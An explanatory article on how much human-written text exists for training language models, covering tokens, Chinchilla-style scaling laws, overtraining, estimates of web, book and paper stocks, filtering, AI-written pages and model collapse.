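# The stock of human-generated training data and when it will run out

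## Tokens, training runs and why models need more text

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text, most of which people wrote. The stock of human-written text is vast but finite, and people add only a limited amount each year. The training runs that produce new models keep growing, and a bigger run generally needs more text. In what year could a single training run use all the suitable human-written text that exists?

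### The units

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, put one token of English at about 0.8 of a word, or four bytes, so a 1,000-word article is about 1,250 tokens. Their paper, which the research group Epoch AI revised in 2024, also contains the best-known forecast of when the text will run out. The ratio varies a little between collections. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It had 96 gigabytes of text, 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, or 0.71 words and 4.2 bytes per token.

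Token counts also depend on the tokenizer and the language. The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4 averages 4.4 characters per token on English web pages and 2.1 on modern Chinese poetry. The model Motif 3 was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens as counted by its own tokenizer, but the technical report *Motif 3* (2026) puts the same text at more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers it compares. A difference of a fifth between two developers' figures may therefore come from their tokenizers alone. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring training data in bytes.

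A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside a model; GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token of a passage, and the training software compares the prediction with the token that follows and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. GPT-3's pretraining covered 300 billion tokens. Researchers call the average error the loss, and a lower loss means a better model. They measure the computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. Passing one token through a model with a billion parameters takes about two billion FLOP.

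An epoch is one full pass over the dataset. If a developer collects one trillion tokens and trains for four epochs, the run uses four trillion tokens, but people had to write only the one trillion unique tokens. One to four epochs is typical, according to Villalobos and colleagues, and training on the same text again helps, though less than new text does in the long run.

Raw web text goes through two cleaning steps before it becomes a training dataset. The first, deduplication, removes copies. Common Crawl, the free public archive behind most open training datasets, holds over 250 billion captured pages but only 75 billion distinct web addresses. The second, filtering, removes text too poor to help. Villalobos and colleagues think that developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of deduplicated web text without much harm to the model, so 100 trillion tokens of it would yield 10 to 40 trillion.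 The range is wide because it is based on only two filtering experiments and researchers have no agreed measure of text quality.

### How much text a run needs

A simple formula links the three quantities that define a pretraining run:

C = 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. The 6 comes from Kaplan and colleagues. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP. Working backward to find how each parameter contributed to the error takes about twice as many, adding another four. The formula omits some smaller operations, such as those that grow with the length of the passage, but it is still close. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens should take 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and the reported budget for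 one such model was 5.76 × 10²³.

The formula allows a compute budget to be divided in different ways. With 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a developer can train 100 billion parameters on one trillion tokens, or 50 billion parameters on two trillion. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra compute should go into parameters, with data growing only as C to the power 0.27. Under that rule, a hundredfold increase in compute needs only about 3.5 times more text, so a shortage would have been far off. Developers built accordingly, training GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion parameters) and several other large models of the period on about 300 billion tokens each, whatever their size.

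Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned this finding. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split of compute between parameters and tokens in three ways. First, they trained each model size for several lengths of time and recorded which size had the lowest loss at every level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and looked for the model size with the lowest loss for each. Third, they fitted an equation to all the final losses at once. By all three methods, they estimated that parameters and tokens should grow in nearly equal proportion as compute increases, with exponents for tokens of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54. The older study was wrong partly because it trained every model on a single schedule designed for one length of run, and partly because many of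 its models were very small.

The test was a model called Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times the tokens. It beat Gopher on nearly everything, including a broad exam of academic subjects, where it scored 67.6 percent against Gopher's 60.0. Chinchilla had 20 training tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher and fewer than two for GPT-3. Twenty tokens per parameter became the field's rule of thumb for compute-optimal training, which means choosing the N and D that give the best model for a fixed amount of compute.

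The fitted equation shows why bigger models need more text at all:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part no model can remove, because human text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the number of parameters, N, grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training data, D, grows. If a developer adds parameters but no text, the third term does not change, so the loss can never fall below E + B/D^β however large the model becomes. Reducing the loss with the least compute requires shrinking both terms together. Because Hoffmann and colleagues found α and β to be close, this means growing N and D at about the same rate.

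From here the demand for text takes two lines of algebra. If D = 20N, then N = D/20. Putting this into C = 6ND gives C = 6D²/20, and therefore

D = √(20C/6)

Text grows with the square root of compute, so 100 times more compute requires 10 times more data (and 10 times more parameters).

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²³ | 65 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 650 billion | 13 trillion |
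| 5 × 10²⁷ | 6.5 trillion | 130 trillion |

The middle row is roughly the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would write 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Seventy trillion words is close to 90 trillion tokens, so the run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the bottom row would need about a year and a half of their work.

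Hoffmann and colleagues could compare only two large runs, Chinchilla and Gopher, to test their ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. None of their models trained on its data more than once, so the ratio strictly describes fresh text. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15 percent, but they reran the fit under three interpretations of the counts and got about 20 each time. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, argue that the Chinchilla equation wrongly treats model size and data as independent. They added one exponent that links the two and predicted held-out runs better. On Farseer, a large public set of runs, their equation gives an optimal ratio that falls as compute grows. Extrapolated to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well past any run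 in the data, it gives 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, while the standard equation gives about 380. On their own runs, though, the ratio rises with compute. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), however, finds the plain square-root rule in both the Chinchilla data and Farseer.

This disagreement matters less for the supply of text than it seems to, because the number of tokens needed at a given level of compute grows with the square root of the ratio of tokens to parameters. A ratio of 380 instead of 20 is 19 times higher but requires only 4.4 times as many tokens. The trends of Videau and colleagues imply that a hundredfold increase in compute requires about seven or eight times as much text on Farseer and about twelve times as much on their own runs. Ten times is a fair middle figure, though a developer with different data or a different training recipe may well find another.

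### Overtraining and mixture-of-experts models

Many developers deliberately overtrain their models, meaning they use more training tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal, which in practice means more than about 20. They do this because smaller models take less compute to run. Producing a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so a model half the size needs about half as much compute each time somebody uses it. With enough users, this saving outweighs the somewhat less efficient training run.

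Overtraining uses more text, but the amount grows more slowly than the ratio of tokens to parameters. For any ratio r, the same algebra gives D = √(rC/6), so raising r from 20 to 100 with the same compute multiplies D by √5, or about 2.2. At 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer would train 290 billion parameters on 29 trillion tokens, instead of the compute-optimal 650 billion on 13 trillion. The rest of the fivefold increase in r comes from shrinking the model. Keeping the model at its original size would take five times as much text and five times as much compute.

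Meta's Llama 3 models, released in 2024, were heavily overtrained. The version with 70 billion parameters had 214 tokens per parameter. The 8-billion version had roughly 1,900, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), nearly a hundred times the Chinchilla ratio. Villalobos and colleagues note that the largest models tend to be less overtrained, because overtraining is most expensive at that scale. They also modelled a developer who maximizes profit. Depending on how strongly customers respond to price and quality, the best policy was close to the Chinchilla ratio, about five times that ratio, or around a hundred times it for a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They chose five times as a reasonable guess.

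Running a model many times on the same problem and keeping a correct answer further favors training smaller models on more text, since a small model can make more attempts with the same compute. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, included the compute used for those attempts and found that the best ratio was far above 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained some heavily overtrained models, which beat the Chinchilla-style ones. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the size of the effect in frontier models is less certain than its direction.

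A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion for each token, according to the report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

For mixture-of-experts models, N in C = 6ND stands for the active parameters, an approximation that *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) describes as widely adopted. Sparsity tends to raise the demand for text. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports that, at a fixed compute budget, the best number of active parameters falls as models become sparser, and with C fixed, a smaller N allows a larger D. Sparsity also makes the word "overtrained" ambiguous, because the ratio of tokens to parameters depends on which parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro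 trained on 33 trillion tokens, which is about 670 per active parameter but about 21 per parameter in total.

### Three questions about supply

When people talk about "running out of data", they often mix up three questions about supply that have different answers: how much data exists, how much of it a developer is allowed to use, and how much of it would improve a model.

The total stock of text includes private messages, company files and books that nobody has scanned. Permission to train on text depends on law, contracts and the wishes of the people who own or wrote it. That permission can change overnight while the text stays the same, as when a website starts to refuse the programs that collect pages for training. Private chats exist in bulk but are mostly off limits, and Villalobos and colleagues call training on them a grave violation of users' privacy. Text can also be available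 but not useful. Anyone may use the thousandth copy of a standard software licence, for example, but a model learns almost nothing from it. Usefulness can change too, since a better filter or training method can get more out of the same pages.

Training does not use text up, so the phrase "running out" can also be misleading. The next model can train on the same pages as the last one. The forecasts try to estimate when a single training run would need as much text as exists, leaving no new text to add for a larger run. Villalobos and colleagues start with the stock, which is all the public text that exists at a given time. They subtract the low-quality part and add an allowance for repeated epochs to get the effective stock, which can be compared with D. This calculation accounts for both whether text exists and whether it is useful, but it does not subtract public text that developers may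 not be allowed to use.

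## How much text the public web holds

Nobody has a complete copy of the web, so researchers have to estimate its size. Villalobos and colleagues made one estimate from the number of pages in Google's index and another from the number of people who use the internet. They also estimated the text in Common Crawl, which publishes counts of its own pages. The figures below come from the 2024 revision of their study and cover text of any quality.

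| Body of text | Median (trillion tokens) | 95% interval (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web (pages that search engines list) | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including what search engines cannot reach | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |

### Counting pages through Google

Researchers can estimate the size of Google's index from the number of results Google reports for a word. If a word appears on 1 percent of web pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Villalobos and colleagues did this for 100 words, from very common to rare, taking each word's frequency from a large cleaned set of web pages called RefinedWeb. The estimates varied widely from word to word, with a median of 250 billion pages, a mean of 330 billion, and a 95 percent interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

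The technique comes from a 2016 study by van den Bosch and colleagues, who found only tens of billions of pages. Villalobos and colleagues attribute most of the difference to getting their result counts from Google's API, which gives about twice as many results as the ordinary search page for the same word.

The other two inputs are firmer. The average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes:

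250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Villalobos and colleagues got their published median of 510 trillion by giving each of the three inputs a probability distribution, drawing random values from all of them many times, and taking the median of the results. If the medians of those distributions were 250 billion, 7,000 and 4, the simulation would give about 440 trillion, the same as simple multiplication. But the ranges are lopsided around those values. Bytes per token run from 2 to 5, and a log-normal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with those limits has its median at √(2 × 5), or about 3.2. Using 3.2 instead of 4 raises the total to about 550 trillion. The range for pages also pushes the total up, because its midpoint on the logarithmic scale is about 350 billion. The exact result depends on how they fitted each curve, but this skew probably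 explains the extra 70 trillion.

The width of the interval matters more than the median, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the number of pages, which is estimated from Google's result counts. The upper limit for pages is twelve times the lower one, compared with 2.5 times for bytes per token and 1.3 times for bytes per page.

Common Crawl may also not be a fair sample of the web. About 45 percent of its pages are in English, while one observatory of online languages estimates that 20 percent of web content is. In a set of slides titled *Common Crawl*, Nagel (2023), one of the archive's engineers, gives reasons to expect some bias toward English. The crawler, the program that fetches the pages, lists English as its preferred language in its requests and runs from a data center in Virginia, so some multilingual sites send it their English version. Villalobos and colleagues calculate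 that correcting a bias of this size would multiply their estimate by at most 2.25, which is well inside the interval.

### Counting the people who write

The user-based estimate starts from how much text people put online in a year. Using the statistics that large platforms report, Villalobos and colleagues arrived at 180 to 500 trillion tokens for 2024. They assumed that the average user writes the same amount every year, so that output in earlier years depends only on how many people were online. In simplified form:

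S = T × (sum over all years up to 2024 of U(year) / U(2024))

The stock of text on the public web can be estimated from the amount uploaded in 2024 and the number of internet users each year. The number of users is world population multiplied by the share of people online, which follows an S-shaped curve that passes 50 percent in 2016. All internet use so far equals roughly ten years of use at the 2024 level. With uploads in 2024 near 300 trillion tokens, the stock is about 3,100 trillion tokens.

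The growth curve matched the recent slowdown in monthly submissions to the forum site Reddit better than a plain exponential or S-shaped curve did. This supports the shape of the curve but not the estimate of how much each person writes.

The total includes text on closed platforms that search engines cannot read, as well as text that people have since deleted. It is therefore an upper bound for the indexed web, and at most it shows that the estimate of 510 trillion is not absurdly high.

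### Two figures for Common Crawl

The estimate of 130 trillion tokens for Common Crawl comes from the same multiplication, using the archive's 75 billion distinct web addresses in place of Google's 250 billion pages. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) instead extracted the text of everything Common Crawl had captured before 2023 and counted 240 trillion tokens. Their collection, DCLM-Pool, is now a standard starting point for research on filtering.

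The gap exists because Common Crawl captures many pages repeatedly. By February 2023, according to Nagel, it had made 240 billion captures of only 70 billion addresses. DCLM-Pool's 200 billion documents far outnumber those addresses, so most of the documents must be repeat captures.

DCLM-Pool holds 240 trillion tokens, 1.8 times the 130 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimate for Common Crawl. It has 2.7 times as many documents as their estimate has addresses, but its documents are shorter, at 1,200 tokens each instead of 1,750, probably because the software used to extract the pool's text strips out menus and footers. Together, these two differences account for the gap (2.7 × 1,200/1,750 = 1.8). At 1,200 tokens each, Nagel's 70 billion addresses would hold 84 trillion tokens, so Common Crawl has perhaps 80 to 130 trillion tokens if each address counts once.

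The number of addresses is only a rough measure of the number of distinct texts, however. A news site's front page changes daily at the same address, and thousands of addresses may carry the same page. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) started with 184.9 billion documents from crawls between 2013 and 2024 and had 41.4 billion left after deleting exact copies. Some of that drop may come from removing pages in other languages, so the 22 percent that remained is a minimum for the unique share.

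Many near-copies also remained. Some sites generate a salary calculator for every state or a tax page for every district, all with the same wording and different numbers. The largest groups of such pages contained hundreds of thousands of documents, and in the most repetitive group, 99.96 percent were redundant.

### How much text survives filtering

Villalobos and colleagues assume that 10 to 40 percent of the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens are usable, which leaves between 50 and 200 trillion. They then adjust for the fact that models can train on the same text more than once, which raises the effective stock to about 300 trillion tokens.

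This range is based on two experiments. The first produced RefinedWeb, a dataset of five trillion tokens that outperformed hand-picked collections, using filters that removed about 30 percent of the text, not counting deduplication. In the second, Marion and colleagues cut Common Crawl to 20 percent of its original size with ordinary filters, then got the best results by discarding half of what remained. Neither result leads directly to the range's upper limit of 40 percent.

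The 2022 version of the study was much stricter. It assumed that good training text was about half web pages and half curated sources such as books and scientific papers, which gave an estimate of only about 10 trillion tokens. After RefinedWeb showed that models trained on well-filtered web text could outperform those trained on curated text, Villalobos and colleagues raised their estimate of high-quality text fivefold.

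Open datasets can help test the range, but the raw comparison is misleading. DCLM-Baseline, the cleaned dataset that Li, Fang and colleagues made from DCLM-Pool, has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6 percent of the pool. Most of what they removed was repeated or in other languages, so the 1.6 percent is a poor measure of how much of the pool is good text. For another dataset, *Dolma* (2024), keeping only English pages removed 61.7 percent of the data by volume. Removing the most repeated paragraphs raised the total to 84.2 percent, before the main quality filters were applied.

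A fairer comparison is with the unique English text in Common Crawl, which can be estimated in two ways. The first is to take 45 percent of 130 trillion tokens, which gives 58 trillion. The second uses *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), which found that an English filter keeps 28.2 percent of the tokens in DCLM-Pool, or 68 trillion. Dividing that by the pool's 2.9 documents per address gives about 24 trillion. The size of FineWeb, a widely used English dataset, comes from *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026).

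| Dataset | Tokens (trillion) | Share of unique English text |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 18.5 | 32 to 77% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 | 7 to 16% |
| CuraWeb | 2 | 3 to 8% |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational pages from FineWeb) | 1.3 | 2 to 5% |

The upper figure for FineWeb is too high, because FineWeb includes crawls from after 2022, which the 24 trillion figure leaves out. With that correction, the range of 10 to 40 percent looks reasonable for light filtering, while strict filters keep about 10 percent or less. If developers needed text filtered as strictly as DCLM-Baseline, the stock would be perhaps half of what Villalobos and colleagues assume.

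How selectively developers can filter web text depends on the size of the training run. Li, Fang and colleagues tested several cutoffs for their final filter on a model with seven billion parameters. Keeping the top 10 percent of documents gave a score of 41.0 on a set of 22 tasks, compared with 39.8 for the top 15 percent and 38.7 for the top 20 percent. But the run used only 138 billion tokens, less than 2 percent of the 7.85 trillion available. A developer who needs 30 trillion tokens cannot be that selective.

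Mohri and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which text is scarce and compute plentiful. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from DCLM-Pool, filtered it in five ways, and trained models of different sizes on each version for many epochs. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered sample. Even adding documents with their words in random order improved the larger models after enough training, perhaps because related words still appeared in the same document.

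Mohri and colleagues predict from further runs, on samples of up to 10 billion tokens, that training on the whole 240-trillion-token pool could beat training on a RefinedWeb-style selection at around 10³⁰ FLOP. This is a very long extrapolation, and 10³⁰ FLOP is about twenty times the compute at which Villalobos and colleagues expect a run to use the entire effective stock. Filtering should therefore still improve results for any run within their forecast, but the best filter will likely let more text through as runs grow.

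A better filter can also keep text that older ones discarded. Standard rules catch garbled text by discarding pages with too few alphabetic characters, but this also removes a lot of mathematics. When Li, Zhou and colleagues relaxed this and similar rules for CuraWeb, 34.2 billion of their 39.1 billion documents passed, compared with 12.7 billion under the standard rules. A second filter, which used a model to score the writing, reduced this to 23.2 billion, still nearly twice as many as the standard rules kept. The final dataset is small because they then removed near-copies and sampled mainly from the best remaining documents.

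### How fast the web grows

New text could postpone a shortage, but nobody has measured well how fast it arrives. The plain text on an average page grew by 2 to 4 percent a year between 2013 and 2021. The number of pages is harder to measure. Van den Bosch and colleagues tracked the size of Google's index for nine years and found that it fluctuated around a stable average, although people were adding pages throughout.

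Link rot, the tendency of web links to stop working as sites close or move, may account for part of this. Most studies put it at between 2 and 16 percent of links a year. If a tenth of all pages vanish each year and the total stays level, people must be creating new pages at about 10 percent a year. Google may also be holding its index at a fixed size and dropping the least useful pages. Other indicators suggest slower growth. The number of internet users rises by about 2 to 4 percent a year and the number of Wikipedia pages by 2.6 percent, while posts per Twitter user were not rising. Villalobos and colleagues settled on growth of 0 to 10 percent a year.

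At 5 percent annual growth, the indexed web would gain about 25 trillion tokens a year, of which 2.5 to 10 trillion would pass the quality cut. Uncertainty about the growth rate has a limited effect, because growth of 20 percent instead of 10 percent would leave the stock 2.4 times larger after a decade, and training datasets were growing by about the same factor every year.

Recent crawls fit the assumed range. Common Crawl's *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) reports 2.16 billion pages, including 783 million at addresses the crawler had never visited. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 479 million new addresses, and its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports about 700 million. At nine to twelve crawls a year, that is 4 to 9 billion new addresses a year, or 6 to 13 percent of the 75 billion in the 2024 study. This is only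 a loose test of the range, because the crawler fetches a limited number of pages from each site and an address that is new to it may lead to an old page.

The cumulative count of distinct addresses can keep rising even if the web stays the same size, because new pages replace dead ones. This happens in both versions of the model in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026), which treats each crawl as a sample from a changing population of pages. In the simpler version, a crawl catches a share c of the existing pages, and a share α of pages survives from one crawl to the next, so two crawls t rounds apart have c × α^t of their pages in common. This did not fit Common Crawl's record from 2020 to 2025, so the other version divides the population into a stable core that every crawl catches and a shifting remainder.

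Common Crawl's 75 billion addresses therefore include many pages that no longer exist. Link rot shrinks Google's index, but it hardly matters for training, because developers can still use the text of pages that were archived before they disappeared.

Some valuable sources are producing less new text. Stack Overflow is a website where programmers ask and answer technical questions. According to Huxiu's *AI 正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, monthly questions fell from over 200,000 to under 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. The share of unanswered questions rose from 19.9 to 25.7 percent.

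The loss is tiny in tokens. It would be about two billion a year, even at 1,000 tokens for each missing question and its answers. The lost content is a bigger concern, because old answers do not cover new software, and programmers who ask a chatbot instead leave no public record of the solution.

### Pages written by AI

Language models write a growing share of what people post online. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots through a program that detects AI-written text. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10 percent of pages showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the figure was 35 percent.

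The 10 percent figure is the better guide to the web as a whole, because Pew Research Center could find a publication date for only 10 to 15 percent of pages, and these are not a random subset. The detector also makes mistakes. It flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which must have been written by people. It agreed with a more accurate commercial detector on 96 percent of pages, but agreement would be high even by chance when only about a tenth of pages are positive. Both detectors did show the same rise over time, and Pew Research Center cites Internet Archive data that gave the same 35 percent for newly published websites. The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026) mentions a higher estimate, for online articles only, from the firm Graphite, which found that AI now writes as many as people do.

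In the first half of 2026, AI text appeared on about 9 percent of .com pages, 5 percent of .org pages, and 1 percent of .edu and .gov pages.

Excluding AI-generated text changes the estimate of the existing stock only slightly. Its share on .com sites in 2024 was between 4 and 5 percent, which is small compared with the estimate's range of 130 to 2,100 trillion tokens. The effect on new text is larger. If a third of new text comes from AI, growth of 5 percent a year becomes about 3.3 percent for human writing.

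AI models could also add a large amount of text to the web. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. That is close to what the indexed web would gain in a year if it grew by 10 percent, but most of this output went to individual users and never appeared on a public page.

### Model collapse

AI text could dilute training data and also cause model collapse, a decline in quality that occurs when successive models each train on the previous one's output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described it in 2023 and published their results in *Nature* in 2024.

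Models trained on other models' output get worse mostly because rare material drops out by chance. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain bird. A model that has learned this frequency perfectly and writes 1,000 documents has a 37 percent chance of never mentioning the bird. If it never does, and the next model trains only on those documents, neither that model nor its successors can learn about the bird. Common subjects are unlikely to disappear this way, so each generation covers a narrower range than the last. At first this is hard to notice, because average performance can hold steady or even improve. Later the models mix up concepts and repeat themselves. For example, one model responded to a passage about church towers with a list of jackrabbits after nine generations of training on its own output.

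The same thing happens if we draw M numbers at random from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, estimate the curve's center from them, draw the next M numbers from the estimated curve, and repeat. The first estimate is typically off by σ/√M. Each generation adds an independent error, so after n generations the center is typically off by σ√(n/M). With samples of 1,000, this is 3 percent of σ after one generation and 32 percent after a hundred. The estimated width of the curve also drifts toward zero.

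Both examples assume that each generation discards the human data and trains only on the latest output. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that this is unrealistic, since old text stays online when new text appears. When they let generated text accumulate alongside the original human text, collapse did not occur. In the bird example, the original documents would stay in the training set, so every new model could learn about the bird.

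The web today is much closer to the case that Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied. Nine in ten pages in the Pew sample show no significant sign of AI, and ordinary web training looks unlikely to cause a runaway collapse. But AI text may still be less useful than human text. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which repeated training on generated text brought diminishing or even negative returns, and others in which mixing in human data or using more varied data reduced the damage.

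Developers can also try to filter out AI text. A detector with an error rate like that of Pew's would wrongly remove only about 1 percent of human pages. It is harder to estimate how many AI pages it would miss, especially after a person has edited them. Detection would be easier for models whose developers add watermarks, which are statistical patterns in a model's choice of words.

Large models' tolerance for junk may not extend to chatbot text, because Mohri and colleagues ran their experiments on pages from before 2023, which contain almost none of it. They also warn that false text can be harmful when it looks just like good writing. A careless chatbot user can easily publish a great deal of such text.

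Old archives are the safest source of human text. DCLM-Pool ends before 2023, and nearly everything in it dates from before ChatGPT. A developer could rely on such a collection for most subjects and accept newer pages only from sites with little AI writing, but the resulting model would learn less about later events.

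## Books, scientific papers and other long documents

Printed books are another large archive of text from before chatbots, and the full text of most of them has never been on the public web. Books, journal articles, theses, patents and court decisions together form a second stock that only partly overlaps with the indexed web.

### Why developers want long, edited text

An editor and often several reviewers have checked an academic book, so it should contain fewer mistakes and more facts per sentence than an average web page. Academic books are also long, and a proof on page 200 may depend on a definition on page 10. A model can learn to connect passages that far apart only from texts that contain such connections, which are rare in web pages. *FinePDFs* (2025), from the AI company Hugging Face, describes a dataset the company built from PDF files. The dataset's median document has about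 5,300 characters, twice the median of the web datasets it was compared with. Its longest 5 percent of documents exceed 68,000 characters, compared with 11,000 to 13,000 for the web datasets.

It is less clear that editing makes text better for training. The Pile, a 2020 collection, combined web pages with hand-picked sources such as books, papers, patents and court opinions. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues filtered 96 Common Crawl snapshots down to 15 trillion tokens. Models trained on this text performed better than models trained on other open datasets, including The Pile, according to *FineWeb*, a summary of the work on the education site DAIR.AI. RefinedWeb had already given a similar result. But the FineWeb test models had only 1.8 billion parameters, and the usual benchmarks for models of that size consist of short questions, which don't test whether a model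 can follow a long argument.

The PDF experiments are more favorable to long documents. Hugging Face trained models with 1.67 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens from each of several datasets. PDFs alone did about as well as a mixture of two strictly filtered web datasets, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. With PDFs added, that mixture beat Nemotron-CC v2, the strongest web dataset in the comparison, and a mixture with 25 percent educational PDFs did best. The models processed at most 4,096 tokens at a time, about ten pages, so the gain must come from the documents' content, and any benefit from their long-range structure would be additional.

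Developers of large models seem to agree that such text is worth the effort. DeepSeek, for example, says in its report on DeepSeek-V4 that it particularly emphasized scientific papers and technical reports.

### Counting the books

Taycher (2010), a software engineer at Google, put the number of books in the world at 129,864,880. Google counted bound volumes, with identical copies counted once, so two editions of *Hamlet* with different forewords count as two books. According to Kehe's news article *Google*, a hardback and a paperback also count separately, while several pamphlets bound together count once. Google started with nearly a billion catalogue records, then removed duplicates and items that were not books, including eight million microforms.

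HowStuffWorks' *How Many Books Are There in the World?* cites a UNESCO estimate of 2.2 million new titles a year. At that rate, the total would reach about 165 million by the end of 2026, but this is partly guesswork, and the true rate may be higher. According to Publishers Weekly (2026), more than four million books with ISBNs, the serial numbers on most modern books, came out in the United States alone in 2025. Only 642,242 came from traditional publishers, though, and one title can have a separate ISBN for each format.

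Harvard's library scans give the best measure of length. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Books 1.0*, counted 248 billion tokens in 1,075,899 catalogued volumes, or 230,783 per volume. About 71,000 of those volumes have no text, however, and leaving them out raises the average to 247,000 tokens over 392 pages. Books in a research library are probably longer than most. A novel of 80,000 words has about 100,000 tokens, which makes a reasonable lower figure:

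165 million books × 100,000 to 247,000 tokens ≈ 16 to 41 trillion tokens

Both ends of the range are probably too high, because they count every edition as new text and publishers reprint popular books for centuries. Only about 4 percent of Harvard's volumes were near-copies of another, but the share among all published editions is probably higher, since a library has little reason to buy the same text twice.

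Other documents can also be estimated by multiplying their number by their length, but the inputs are much less reliable. Except in the row for books, the table below uses round assumptions for both, and any row could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

| Kind of document | Number (million) | Tokens each | Total (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 165 | 100,000 to 247,000 | 16 to 41 |
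| Journal articles | 100 to 200 | 5,000 to 10,000 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Theses | 5 to 10 | 80,000 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Patents | 50 to 150 | 10,000 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Court decisions | 50 to 150 | 2,000 to 4,000 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

Even with errors of that size, books very likely hold most of the text. An average Harvard volume is as long as about thirty scientific papers. PDFs have no separate row because PDF is a file format, and many of the papers, theses and court decisions circulate in it.

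### What is digital, and what is out of copyright

Google had scanned 12 million books by June 2010, according to Computerworld, and in 2019 the company put the total at more than 40 million. At the lengths above, 40 million books hold 4 to 10 trillion tokens. Other developers cannot simply download Google's scans, but publishers also have digital files of most recent books.

The part that anyone may copy is smaller still. In the United States, copyright has expired on books published before 1931. HathiTrust, a digital library shared by many universities, has about 18 million volumes and treats roughly 7 million of them as public domain. Those 7 million would contain 0.7 to 1.7 trillion tokens. The public-domain share of Harvard's collection is much higher, at 91 percent, but the collection is unusually old, with at least 60 percent of its volumes dating from 1820 to 1920. A model can learn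 much about language, history and law from such books, but their medicine and chemistry are a century out of date.

### Open collections

Cargnelutti and colleagues released the text of Harvard's 983,004 public-domain volumes, 242 billion tokens, for noncommercial use. Google had scanned the books from 2006 onward. The team retrieved the files, labelled languages and topics, and listed likely duplicates without deleting them.

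Two broader collections gather text that is in the public domain or under an open license. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of eight terabytes, or about two trillion tokens at four bytes each. *Common Corpus* (2025) is also about two trillion tokens. The collections share some sources, so their sizes should not be added together. Both also include material other than long documents, such as computer code.

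FinePDFs is larger, at about three trillion tokens. PDFs make up only 0.6 percent of Common Crawl's files, and builders of open datasets had mostly ignored them. A PDF stores instructions for placing characters on a page, so software has to work out where the columns and paragraphs are. Common Crawl also cut off files at one megabyte for years, which damaged a quarter of the PDFs in one crawl. Hugging Face went back to 303 million web addresses for complete copies, but many of the older links were dead, and it recovered 137 million usable files.

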